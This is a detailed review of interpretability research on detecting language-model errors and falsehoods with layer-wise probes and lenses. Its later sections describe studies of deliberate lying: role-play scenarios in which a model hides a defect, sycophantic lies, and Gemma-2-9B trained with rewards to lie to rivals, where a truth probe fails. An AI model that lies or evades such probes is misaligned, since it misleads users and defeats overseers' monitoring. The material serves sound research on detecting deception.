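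The researchers trained a separate detector at each layer, using factual questions that people had typed into Google. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose with small fluctuations to 0.877 around layer 20 of 28, then declined gradually. The peak was around layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and around layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, where the curve fluctuated more. These peaks lie at about 71, 44 and 80 per cent of depth, so "the middle layers" describes them only loosely.

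Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each combination of model, dataset and method in their main results, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic. To test whether detectors work on new datasets, they fixed layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B in advance. Most detectors that used only the question still had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88 on datasets they hadn't been trained on.

A probe built from supplied answers may not work on answers a model generates. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction from models' activations on correct and incorrect answers supplied with the datasets. In a pilot with 817 answers that a Qwen2.5-7B chat model generated, this direction had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance. The best probe for supplied answers had reached 0.943 on the same benchmark. The direction was also nearly perpendicular to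 the one computed from the model's own right and wrong answers.

The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and it tested a single direction rather than the full probe. Still, a plausible reason for the failure is that the model usually assigns a high probability to its own wrong answers, so they don't stand out from what it has stored. Supplied wrong answers do stand out, because the model often assigns them a low probability.

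Deliberate falsehoods may be easier to detect than mistakes. Bürger and colleagues put a LLaMA3-8B chat model in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent who has a motive to hide a termite problem. Their classifier, trained on simple statements, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95 per cent accuracy. In these scenarios the prompt contains the truth, so a false reply contradicts something the model has just processed. There is no such contradiction when a model names the wrong capital because it has stored the wrong one.

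### Why detection declines near the output

Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token doesn't require it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A lower score could also mean that the information is still there but harder for a small detector to read. The drop in score can be small. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on supplied answers, linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer and 0.918 at the last.

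Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, consider four explanations for why intermediate layers are better for detecting a model's wrong answers. These layers might contain richer information about meaning, have features better suited to the task, form a more compressed representation, or have a greater effective capacity for information. They turn each explanation into one or more rules for choosing a layer, then check how well a small neural network detects wrong answers at the chosen layer.

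The rule for rich meaning picks the layer whose activations spread over the most directions. There are three rules for task-suited features. One trains a probe at every layer and picks the lowest loss on held-out examples. The others pick the layer where the updates to the probe during training are largest, or agree best across examples. The rule for compression picks the layer where the path from one token's activation to the next bends least. The rule for capacity picks the highest intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe how the activations vary. Averages over five question sets were:

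| Explanation | Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich meaning | Widest spread over directions | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Task-suited features | Lowest held-out loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Task-suited features | Largest updates | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Task-suited features | Most consistent updates | 0.603 | 0.744 |
| Compression | Straightest path | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Capacity | Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |

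This is a weak test of the explanations. Of the three rules for task-suited features, one is among the best and another is among the worst, so a rule may score poorly only because it measures its explanation badly. The straightest-path rule does about as well as held-out loss in Mistral but not in Llama. None of the rules involves changing what the last layers do, so the results can't show what causes the decline.

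The curves for intrinsic dimension suggest a more specific explanation for the later decline in error detection. In many cases, the dimension peaks in the intermediate layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues propose that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and the second reflects the return of details about wording as the model prepares the next token. To support this, they trained linear probes to classify the topics of news articles and encyclopedia entries, and to detect sentences with a word replaced at random. Probes at the first peak did best or nearly best among those at neighbouring layers. This shows that the layer carries information about meaning, but not that the return of wording details causes the decline.

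### Choosing one layer without test labels

Researchers usually use a separate set of labelled examples to choose which layer to probe. Wang and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the layer without labels, although training the probe still requires them.

Their rule estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between activations. For each activation, it takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other activation and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. Under the estimator's assumptions, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ has the density

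$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. The median ratio is then $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

The rule checks the layers from the bottom up for peaks in the intrinsic dimension $d$. It rejects a peak if $d$ soon starts to rise again, keeps rising to the end of a window of, for example, seven layers, and ends up higher than the peak. It then picks the earliest remaining peak, which the researchers call the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension.

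On the five question sets, this rule averaged 0.7253 for Llama and 0.8531 for Mistral, compared with 0.7250 and 0.8457 for held-out loss. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, held-out loss did slightly better (0.7105 against 0.7061). The rule had a clearer advantage on summaries, where it averaged 0.608 and 0.771, against 0.591 and 0.712 for held-out loss. For factual questions, a researcher who already has labels would gain little from the new rule beyond saving some computation, though it may still help when there are too few labelled examples to set any aside.

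The choice of token mattered far more than the choice between these two rules. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating or contradicting itself, and the activation at the last token reflected this. Using the activation at the end of the first sentence instead raised Llama's average from 0.725 to 0.875. Mistral's average rose only from 0.853 to 0.869, since it usually stopped after one sentence.

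### Combining layers

The best layer varies between models and datasets, and neighbouring layers often do nearly as well, so it may be better not to choose just one. Lee and colleagues score each layer by cross-validation on the training data. They divide these data into five parts, train a logistic regression probe on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. They then train probes at the five best layers and average the predicted probabilities. Their results for supplied answers, averaged over three models and three datasets, were:

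| Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, picked afterwards | 0.952 |
| Five best by cross-validation, averaged | 0.954 |

The researchers acknowledge that the gain over the best single layer is tiny. The method is useful in practice because it matches that layer without using test labels to find it. The middle layer, which requires no selection, comes within 0.013.

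In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for using every layer. They fitted a probe to the output of each attention head, kept the best head in each layer, and averaged the scores of those probes across layers before converting them to probabilities. They tested six models on three collections of true and false statements. In all 18 combinations, this average scored 0.6 to 5.2 points of AUROC higher than the single layer that did best on the training data.

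Averaging helps because different layers make partly different errors. Suppose that $m$ layers separate true from false equally well, and that the random errors in their scores have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging then multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

For 32 layers, the improvement is about 5 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.9 and 28 per cent if it is 0.6. The measured improvements ranged from 3 to 27 per cent.

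Unequal weights could in principle do better than a plain average. The weights that maximise the signal-to-noise ratio are $w = \Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ is now the difference between the average layer scores of the two classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of these scores within the classes. In practice, weights estimated this way gave an average AUROC of 0.896, against 0.897 for equal weights. According to Guo and colleagues, the differences between layers mostly repeat what the average already captures. With 32 layers, the method also has to estimate 528 distinct entries of $\Sigma$. When the researchers estimated the weights from only a sixteenth of the training data, the weighted score fell below the plain average in every case, by up to 9.2 points.

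The two studies seem to disagree about averaging all layers, which beats a single layer in Guo and colleagues' study but loses to the best single layer in Lee and colleagues'. A likely reason is that their probes use different inputs. Lee and colleagues use the residual stream, which already contains the sum of everything earlier layers have added. Guo and colleagues use attention head outputs, which contain only what each head computes at its own layer, so a single layer leaves out much more. Lee and colleagues also picked their best layer after seeing the results, which makes it harder to beat than a layer chosen on the training data, as in Guo and colleagues' study.

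The three approaches make different assumptions:

| Approach | Labels needed to choose layers | Main test | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | None | Model's own answers | The first lasting peak marks the most useful layer |
| Five best layers by cross-validation | Yes | Supplied answers | Later examples resemble the labelled ones |
| Equal average over all layers | None | Mostly statements in the prompt | Probes at most layers rank examples the right way round |

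Their scores cannot be compared with one another because the tests differ so much. Guo and colleagues also predicted errors in the models' own answers to TruthfulQA questions. AUROC was 0.71 to 0.81 on that test, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 on the easiest collection of statements.

Negation shows how the last two assumptions can fail. If a researcher cross-validated probes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only affirmative statements about cities, layer 7 would get an almost perfect score, even though a probe from that layer ranks negated statements backwards. An average over all layers would include several such probes. Holding out more affirmative statements would not reveal the problem, so the examples used to choose or combine layers should include negated statements. If the probe is meant to catch the model's own errors, they should also include answers the model generated.

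## How the answer and the model's confidence form across layers

Truth probes are applied to claims that are already complete, but when a model continues "The capital of France is", its layers have to produce the last word. How strongly the activation at "is" favours "Paris" changes with depth, and so does how well the probability of the answer matches the chance that it is right.

### The stages of recall

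Researchers worked out the main stages between 2022 and 2024, mostly on small models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and others, found that the most important components are the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Geva, Bastings and others, then described the route outlined earlier for the invented biographies. MLPs enrich the activation at the subject, here "France", and attention heads in later layers carry the matching attribute to the last position, where it raises the score of "Paris". Between these two stages, information about the relation, "capital of", also moves to the last position.

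Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a somewhat different route in GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. The logit lens shows the country becoming noticeable at the last position in layer 9 and the capital overtaking it in layer 10. Two attention heads, one in each of these layers, copy the country's name to the last position. The MLP in layer 10 then turns the activation from the country towards the capital. The lookup therefore happens at the last position, rather than at the subject as in the 2023 account. A model could use both routes, and the head in layer 9 already converts some countries into capitals as it copies them.

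The layer-10 MLP also shows how the logit lens can be misleading. When Lv and colleagues applied the lens to this MLP's output alone, both the country and the capital had a probability of about zero, because the output is nearly perpendicular to both words' directions. Yet adding that output to the residual stream makes the capital more probable than the country.

### Early guesses and later refinement

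Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to track predictions across the layers of four models. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, that token was one of the ten most frequent in Wikipedia more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. About 80 per cent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

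It is less clear whether the model itself makes the guess. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output from each layer, and when an activation carries little information, the best prediction is a common word. With the logit lens, which adds no learned parameters, rare tokens dominate the early layers. The researchers tested for bias by training a lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most common early prediction, which makes a simple training bias unlikely. But the result may only mean that the first layers don't yet contain enough information to improve on a guess based on word frequency.

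Gupta and colleagues tested factual prompts from the MQuAKE dataset and kept only those the model answered correctly. One-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. In three-token answers, Pythia's first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "City" is after "New York". The researchers suggest that the first token of a long answer comes late because the model must also anticipate the rest. Word frequency is another possible cause, since tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones.

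When the prompt limits the possible answers, the model's processing separates more clearly into two stages. On exam questions with options A to D, the four letters rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. An intervention that doesn't depend on the lens supports this division. The researchers took an activation from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia-6.9B processed an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the activation at an early layer, but it answered with a sentiment label when they inserted it at a later one.

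### The claim that facts appear only at the end

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, argues that most facts don't build up gradually at all. He calls the pattern "late crystallization". For each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, he took the first token of the reference answer $a$ and found the earliest layer at which the logit lens ranks it in the top ten:

$$L_{\text{FEP}} = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{rank}_\ell(a) \le 10\}$$

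If no intermediate layer qualifies, the rule assigns the final layer. The share of answers with that result was:

| Model | Layers | Not in the top ten at any intermediate layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1 |

The rule gives the same score to an answer that first appears at the last layer and to one that never appears, so these figures don't show that the answers appear at the last layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used the tuned lens to track the correct next token in ordinary text through a 12-layer model. The correct token first ranked top at the last layer in 3 per cent of cases and never ranked top in 53 per cent. A rule like Gao's, applied to first place instead of the top ten, would have counted all 56 per cent as late.

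Many of Gao's cases probably belong in the "never" group. He tested base models on questions about misconceptions, and the three whose multiple-choice scores he reports chose the truthful option only about a fifth of the time. The reference answers are mostly whole sentences, so the token he tracked is often a word such as "The" or "You" rather than the fact. On a sentiment task he used as a control, Pythia and Gemma had a late share of 100 per cent, which he attributes to their inability to do the task. A high share on factual questions may likewise mean that the model lacks the fact or would word the answer differently.

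Gao writes in the abstract that the tuned lens "rules out probe artifacts", but ran that control only on Qwen2.5-7B, not on the other model families. The tuned lens gave a late share of 85.7 per cent, almost the same as the logit lens, but the two lenses agreed on the layer for only 74.9 per cent of questions. At least three quarters of the answers that each lens found before the last layer were therefore ones that the other had missed. The reported averages imply that the tuned lens found its answers around layer 8 and the logit lens around layer 23. A likely reason is that the tuned lens ranks common opening words highly in early layers, as it did for Gupta and colleagues. The similar late shares are therefore weak evidence that the choice of lens doesn't matter.

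Gupta and colleagues tracked only the correct answers that the model gave. They found many of these answers halfway through the layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model for which Gao reported the highest late share. Both sets of results still support the weaker claim that facts take longer to reach the output vocabulary than common function words, which first ranked top around layer 5. Training on instructions also affects the late share, which Gao found fell from 85.9 per cent in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 37.3 per cent in the chat version.

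### Using the difference between layers

If the right answer gains probability in the later layers, a decoder can reward that gain. DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and others introduced in a paper published in 2024, scores each plausible next token $v$ by

$$\log p_L(v) - \log p_j(v)$$

where $p_L$ is the final distribution and $p_j$ is the logit-lens distribution at an earlier layer. In Gao's tests, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the truthful option scored highest from 22.2 to 27.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.4 to 22.8 in Mistral-7B, and from 19.0 to 19.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a "truthful minus untruthful" direction to the activations did better in Mistral and Llama (27.1 and 25.3 per cent) and somewhat worse in Qwen (25.6).

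Gao proposes that a model's late share predicts which method suits it, with a threshold near 80 per cent. The evidence comes from only three models, and the difference in Qwen isn't statistically significant. In Qwen, DoLa's rule for picking the early layer almost always chose layer 0 or 1, and this choice was unrelated to the layer where the answer emerged. DoLa therefore doesn't seem to work by finding the layer where a fact appears.

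### How an answer can be readable but invisible

A lens can only detect information that lies along the output directions of words. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the output directions for "Paris" and "Rome" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Halfway through its layers, the network encodes the answer in the third coordinate, as +1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The activation for France is then (0, 0, 1), and the logit lens gives both cities a score of zero. A probe that reads the third coordinate gets every case right. A later layer can convert the third coordinate into a contribution along (1, 0, 0), which makes "Paris" suddenly appear in the lens at that layer.

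Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tested real models for information of this kind. He asked four chat models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages or sports) and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. For each answer and layer, he computed a centroid, the average activation over the training questions to which the model gave that answer. He then measured how often the activation for a new question was closer to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give than to the centroid of any other answer of the same kind.

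This share jumps within a single layer:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Depth (%) | Layer before (%) | At the jump (%) | Peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47 | 32 | 71 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71 | 28 | 67 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62 | 35 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62 | 35 | 74 | 86 |

The share was 6 to 8 per cent with shuffled answers and 11 to 18 per cent with only the spelling of the question. Some information about the answer is therefore present before the jump, perhaps because a person's name already activates associations with a country. The jump was much smaller for sports, the only answers that aren't names.

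Rana tested whether the centroids merely reflect the output words by removing every activation's components along the output directions of all 62 answer names, then rebuilding the centroids. After this removal, a logit lens would have detected almost nothing for those names. The share still stayed at 94 per cent at 90 per cent of depth in Llama-3.1-8B. The test can't distinguish a representation of the country from a plan to output its name, since a plan could also lie outside the output directions.

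The result is compatible with the answer appearing late in a lens, but it comes from an easier test. Picking the nearest of 24 countries requires much less information than ranking one country in the top ten of a whole vocabulary.

Rana also moved activations to test whether the model uses this information. For questions the model got wrong, he added the right answer's centroid minus the centroid of the answer the model gave. At 90 per cent of depth, the model then answered correctly 83 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for random moves of the same length. Before the jump, the move corrected at most 1 per cent of errors. Late moves are large and close to the output, so they may write in the new answer directly. Comparing layers on either side of the jump is more informative, because moves of similar size corrected almost no errors before it and 4 to 16 per cent just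 after. One possible reason is that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, though Rana has not tested this.

### Whether wrong answers take a different path

In Rana's data, activations for the same answer end up in the same region whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model wrongly says that someone is a citizen of Chile, the activation moves to the same region as when the answer really is Chile. At 90 per cent of depth, the centroids identified the given answer in 86 to 94 per cent of questions, while centroids built from true answers identified the true one in only 61 to 75 per cent. The position of an activation is therefore a better guide to what the model will answer than to whether the answer is right. This may help explain why models' own mistakes are harder to detect than false statements that someone else wrote.

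Rana calls a wrong answer a "near miss" if the model picks the right option when asked the same question as multiple choice. In near misses, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest at the layer of the jump, compared with fourth to eighth for other errors. This rank separated near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the final output did about as well (0.77 to 0.82), and the model's confidence in its own reply did worse (0.49 to 0.66). Computing either rank requires knowing the right answer, so a monitor couldn't use them to catch errors in practice.

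Other studies found that wrong answers form differently from right ones. When Gupta and colleagues examined wrong factual answers, the first token of a long answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer. They suggest that wrong facts take less effort to recall, but they didn't test this. For multiple-choice questions, *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) looked at which option each attention head favoured in a 28-layer model. Whether or not the final answer was right, every head favoured option A in the first layer, and most favoured "I don't know" just before the middle. Right and wrong answers differed in the last third of the layers, where no more than about half the heads favoured any one option when the model answered wrongly.

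These findings are compatible because an activation can land in the region for a wrong answer even when the attention heads that feed it promote different answers. Error detectors may partly be picking up that disagreement.

### Confidence at different depths

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration at each layer in eight model families, using multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. They took the answer $\hat y_L$ that the model finally gives and defined the confidence at layer $\ell$ as the logit-lens probability of that answer:

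$$\mathrm{Conf}_\ell = p_\ell(\hat y_L)$$

They then compared this confidence with how often the final answer was right. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, calibration was best slightly before the last layer, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse. At the last layer, LLaMA3's expected calibration error on exam questions was 4.6 per cent in English and averaged 23.1 per cent in the other 14 languages tested.

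Zhou and colleagues think that the last layers adapt to English output at the expense of confidence in other languages. A simpler effect may also contribute. Suppose that a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its average confidence climbs from near zero to 80 per cent. Somewhere on the way the average passes 40 per cent, and calibration error will tend to dip there even if that layer contains no better information about which answers are right. AUROC helps separate the two explanations because it measures ranking alone:

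| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE (%) | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE (%) | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.641 | 24.4 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, rescaled | 20.2 | 0.635 | 9.2 | 0.681 |
| Best single layer | 14.3 | 0.714 | 17.6 | 0.667 |
| Average of several layers | 11.8 | 0.739 | 13.1 | 0.686 |
| Layers chosen for each language | 6.0 | 0.729 | 11.4 | 0.684 |

The rescaled row uses isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy on separate labelled examples. Aya, a multilingual model, is overconfident in every language. Its best single layer ranks answers slightly worse than its last layer, and rescaling the last layer lowers the error more than changing layers does, so the simple effect could account for most of Aya's gain. LLaMA3's earlier layers, by contrast, rank answers clearly better than its last layer, and rescaling the last layer barely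 helps, so useful information seems to get lost near the output.

The same caution applies to the most dramatic result, on mathematics problems in Bengali. With one measure of confidence, LLaMA3's calibration error was 66.0 per cent at the last layer and 1.6 per cent at layer 23. But LLaMA3 got 18 per cent of the problems right, so a constant confidence score of 0.18 would have had a calibration error of zero.

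A further difficulty is that lens probabilities from different depths aren't on the same scale. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured this with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

They fitted $T$ to make the predictions match the actual next tokens as well as possible. A value of 1 means that no correction helps, and a value above 1 means that the probabilities were too extreme. Their main model is recurrent: after 16 ordinary layers, it applies two further blocks of layers four times each. When they stopped it early, the fitted temperatures were:

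| Block applications | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 (full depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 1.511 | 1.477 | 1.505 | 1.019 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 1.447 | 1.483 | 1.435 | 0.906 |

The temperature stays nearly constant at every truncated depth and drops to about 1 only at full depth. If calibration improved along with the computation, the temperature should fall gradually. Dau and colleagues conclude that the output step has specialised in the one depth it was trained on. Two other results support this conclusion. In Huginn-0125, a recurrent model trained with varying numbers of repetitions, the temperature varied by less than 0.05 over a 32-fold range of depth. In their own model, miscalibration accounted for 29.9 per cent of the apparent benefit of depth. Training that model for 1,000 more steps with varying depth cut this share to 5.1 per cent, while the same amount of training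 at fixed depth changed it little.

The sudden drop occurred in a small recurrent model and may not occur in a standard transformer. Removing layers can still make a standard transformer overconfident. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised the fitted temperature from 1.03 at full depth to 1.91. A logit-lens probability of 0.9 from a middle layer therefore doesn't reliably mean a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Correcting the temperature changes the probabilities but not the order of the candidates, so it doesn't affect findings about when an answer first ranks top.

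The last layers can also reduce the model's confidence. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that the final layer promotes common words and pushes the activation away from the right answer. When they blocked both effects, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. They interpret the suppression as protection against the large loss that a confident mistake would cause in training.

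### The output map is also learned

Lens readings at different checkpoints have another complication, because the unembedding matrix itself changes during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, start from the score of a token $v$, which is the product of the last activation $h$ and the token's row $w_v$ in that matrix. If a prime marks the values at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

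$$h'\cdot w'_v - h\cdot w_v = (h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w'_v - w_v)$$

The score of "Paris" may rise because of a better activation, a better output row or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

In three Pythia models, the output matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. He and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of a probe of its activations on a grammar task, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, while the model's output was still at chance. The output matrix also lagged behind the activations in general next-token prediction. Decoding Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 with the output matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats.

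They then trained four small models from the same starting weights, three of which differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between probe and output, and in the slowest model the gap took about twice as long to close. The final losses were nearly equal. This is causal evidence, but it comes from models with 31 million parameters and one run per setting.

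None of these tasks involved recalling facts, which models usually learn later. *LensLapse* (2026) followed the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" through the checkpoints of Pythia-70M. The probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000. "Tokyo" first ranked top at step 8,000, and its probability then rose and fell. For another prompt, "Washington" first ranked top at step 32,000. Both steps came well after the output matrix reorganised, so a slow output map probably doesn't explain the timing. The start of factual recall in larger models is less certain. In Ravfogel and colleagues' measurements, Pythia-6.9B went from recalling almost none of the facts at step 1,000 to about a quarter of them at step 3,000. The output matrix was still reorganising during part of that interval, so some of the rise may reflect a better output map.

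A different lens doesn't easily solve the problem. A tuned lens fitted to an early checkpoint is trained to match that checkpoint's own output, so it shows the same delay. Using the final checkpoint's output matrix is risky too, because training can rotate the whole space of activations. On Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the final matrix raised accuracy on the grammar task from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent, but after the researchers rotated it to line up with the matrix from step 1,000, accuracy was only 56.6 per cent. A probe fitted to the checkpoint's own activations doesn't need an output matrix. He and colleagues recommend reporting the results of such a probe, including its score on the untrained network, alongside the model's own accuracy and the results with output matrices from other checkpoints.

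## When a reading of a model's internal knowledge can be trusted

Suppose a developer fits a truth probe to statements about cities, gets an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out statements, and attaches the probe to a medical assistant. The probe then gives a low score to an answer about a drug dose. To conclude that the dose is probably wrong, the developer has to make four assumptions, any of which can fail. The model has to encode the truth of claims about doses the same way it encodes the truth of claims about cities, and an activation at the end of a long conversation has to be comparable to one at the end of a standalone statement. The model also can't have changed since the test, and wrong answers have to be common enough that a low score usually indicates one.

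### The same kind of truth

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and reported results mainly for the last layer of a Qwen2.5-7B chat model. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's answers, but transfer between most other pairs of sets was poor. The directions that the probes learned had a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs. A probe trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set, and so did the best weighted sum of the other six directions. They conclude that models have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled.

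In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred better. They put true and false statements of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) into the replies of a Llama-3.3-70B chat model. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four but failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

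Ying and colleagues propose that the same activations contain some directions that separate true from false across domains and others that do so in only some domains or just one. To find them, they trained a probe on all domains, removed the component along the probe's direction from every activation, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logic to 100 per cent on a simulated insider-trading case, and the next few directions also worked across domains. After removing these directions and those that only some domains share, they still found directions that separated true from false in one domain but were near chance in the others.

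The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Part of the difference is in how they compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every coordinate equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions mattered much. They weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

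Two probes with the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0. If the activations vary nine times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8, and the two probes will mostly agree. The weighted measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between datasets, and the ordinary one for 56 per cent.

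That close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples. If one probe is nearly perfect on those examples, a probe that agrees with it must also do well. But the comparison does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate encodings. The same objection applies to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), who used difference of means in *Correctness Is a Direction* and found near-perpendicular directions for three question sets in two small models.

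A single probe can also work across all tasks even when their truth directions are perpendicular. If true and false answers differ along the first coordinate in biology and along the second in arithmetic, the direction (1, 1) separates them in both subjects. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse than the specialised probes, and about as well as the sum of the seven separate directions. Both papers therefore support a joint direction for tasks represented in the probe's training data.

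The failure on the seventh set is the important result for the developer. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every domain they tested it on, so its success doesn't predict how it would do on a new one, and they warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. Their five kinds of statement were also simple claims that the probed model had not written. A model's own answer about a drug dose is more like Azizian and colleagues' biology questions, on which probes trained on other tasks did poorly.

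It is also unclear whether the joint direction represents truth. To do well on the dataset with the dishonest instruction, the probe has to score true statements low there and high elsewhere. It must therefore use something besides literal truth, perhaps whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for.

Ying and colleagues' intervention gives another reason for caution. They added truth directions at layer 15 of Llama-8B and measured how the log probability of the right answer changed relative to a wrong one, over 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the odds by about 5 and 7 per cent, far too little to correct many errors. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture whose specific parts produce the causal effect. The choice of test may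 also matter, because the general direction picks up variation related to sycophancy, and adding the sycophancy direction alone lowered the difference even more on these questions.

### The same context

A probe can fail in a new context because of an ambiguity in its training examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value:

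| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true value and the prescribed answer are always the same there, so training a probe for one is exactly the same procedure as training a probe for the other. Nothing in the data determines which of the two the result will track. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the same scores give

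$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. The truth was still decodable, because a new probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe had ranked the rival cases by something closer to the prescribed answer, so its score alone could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

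Ally-only probes sometimes work. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true value, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Testing on more ally conversations would not have distinguished these probes from the one that failed.

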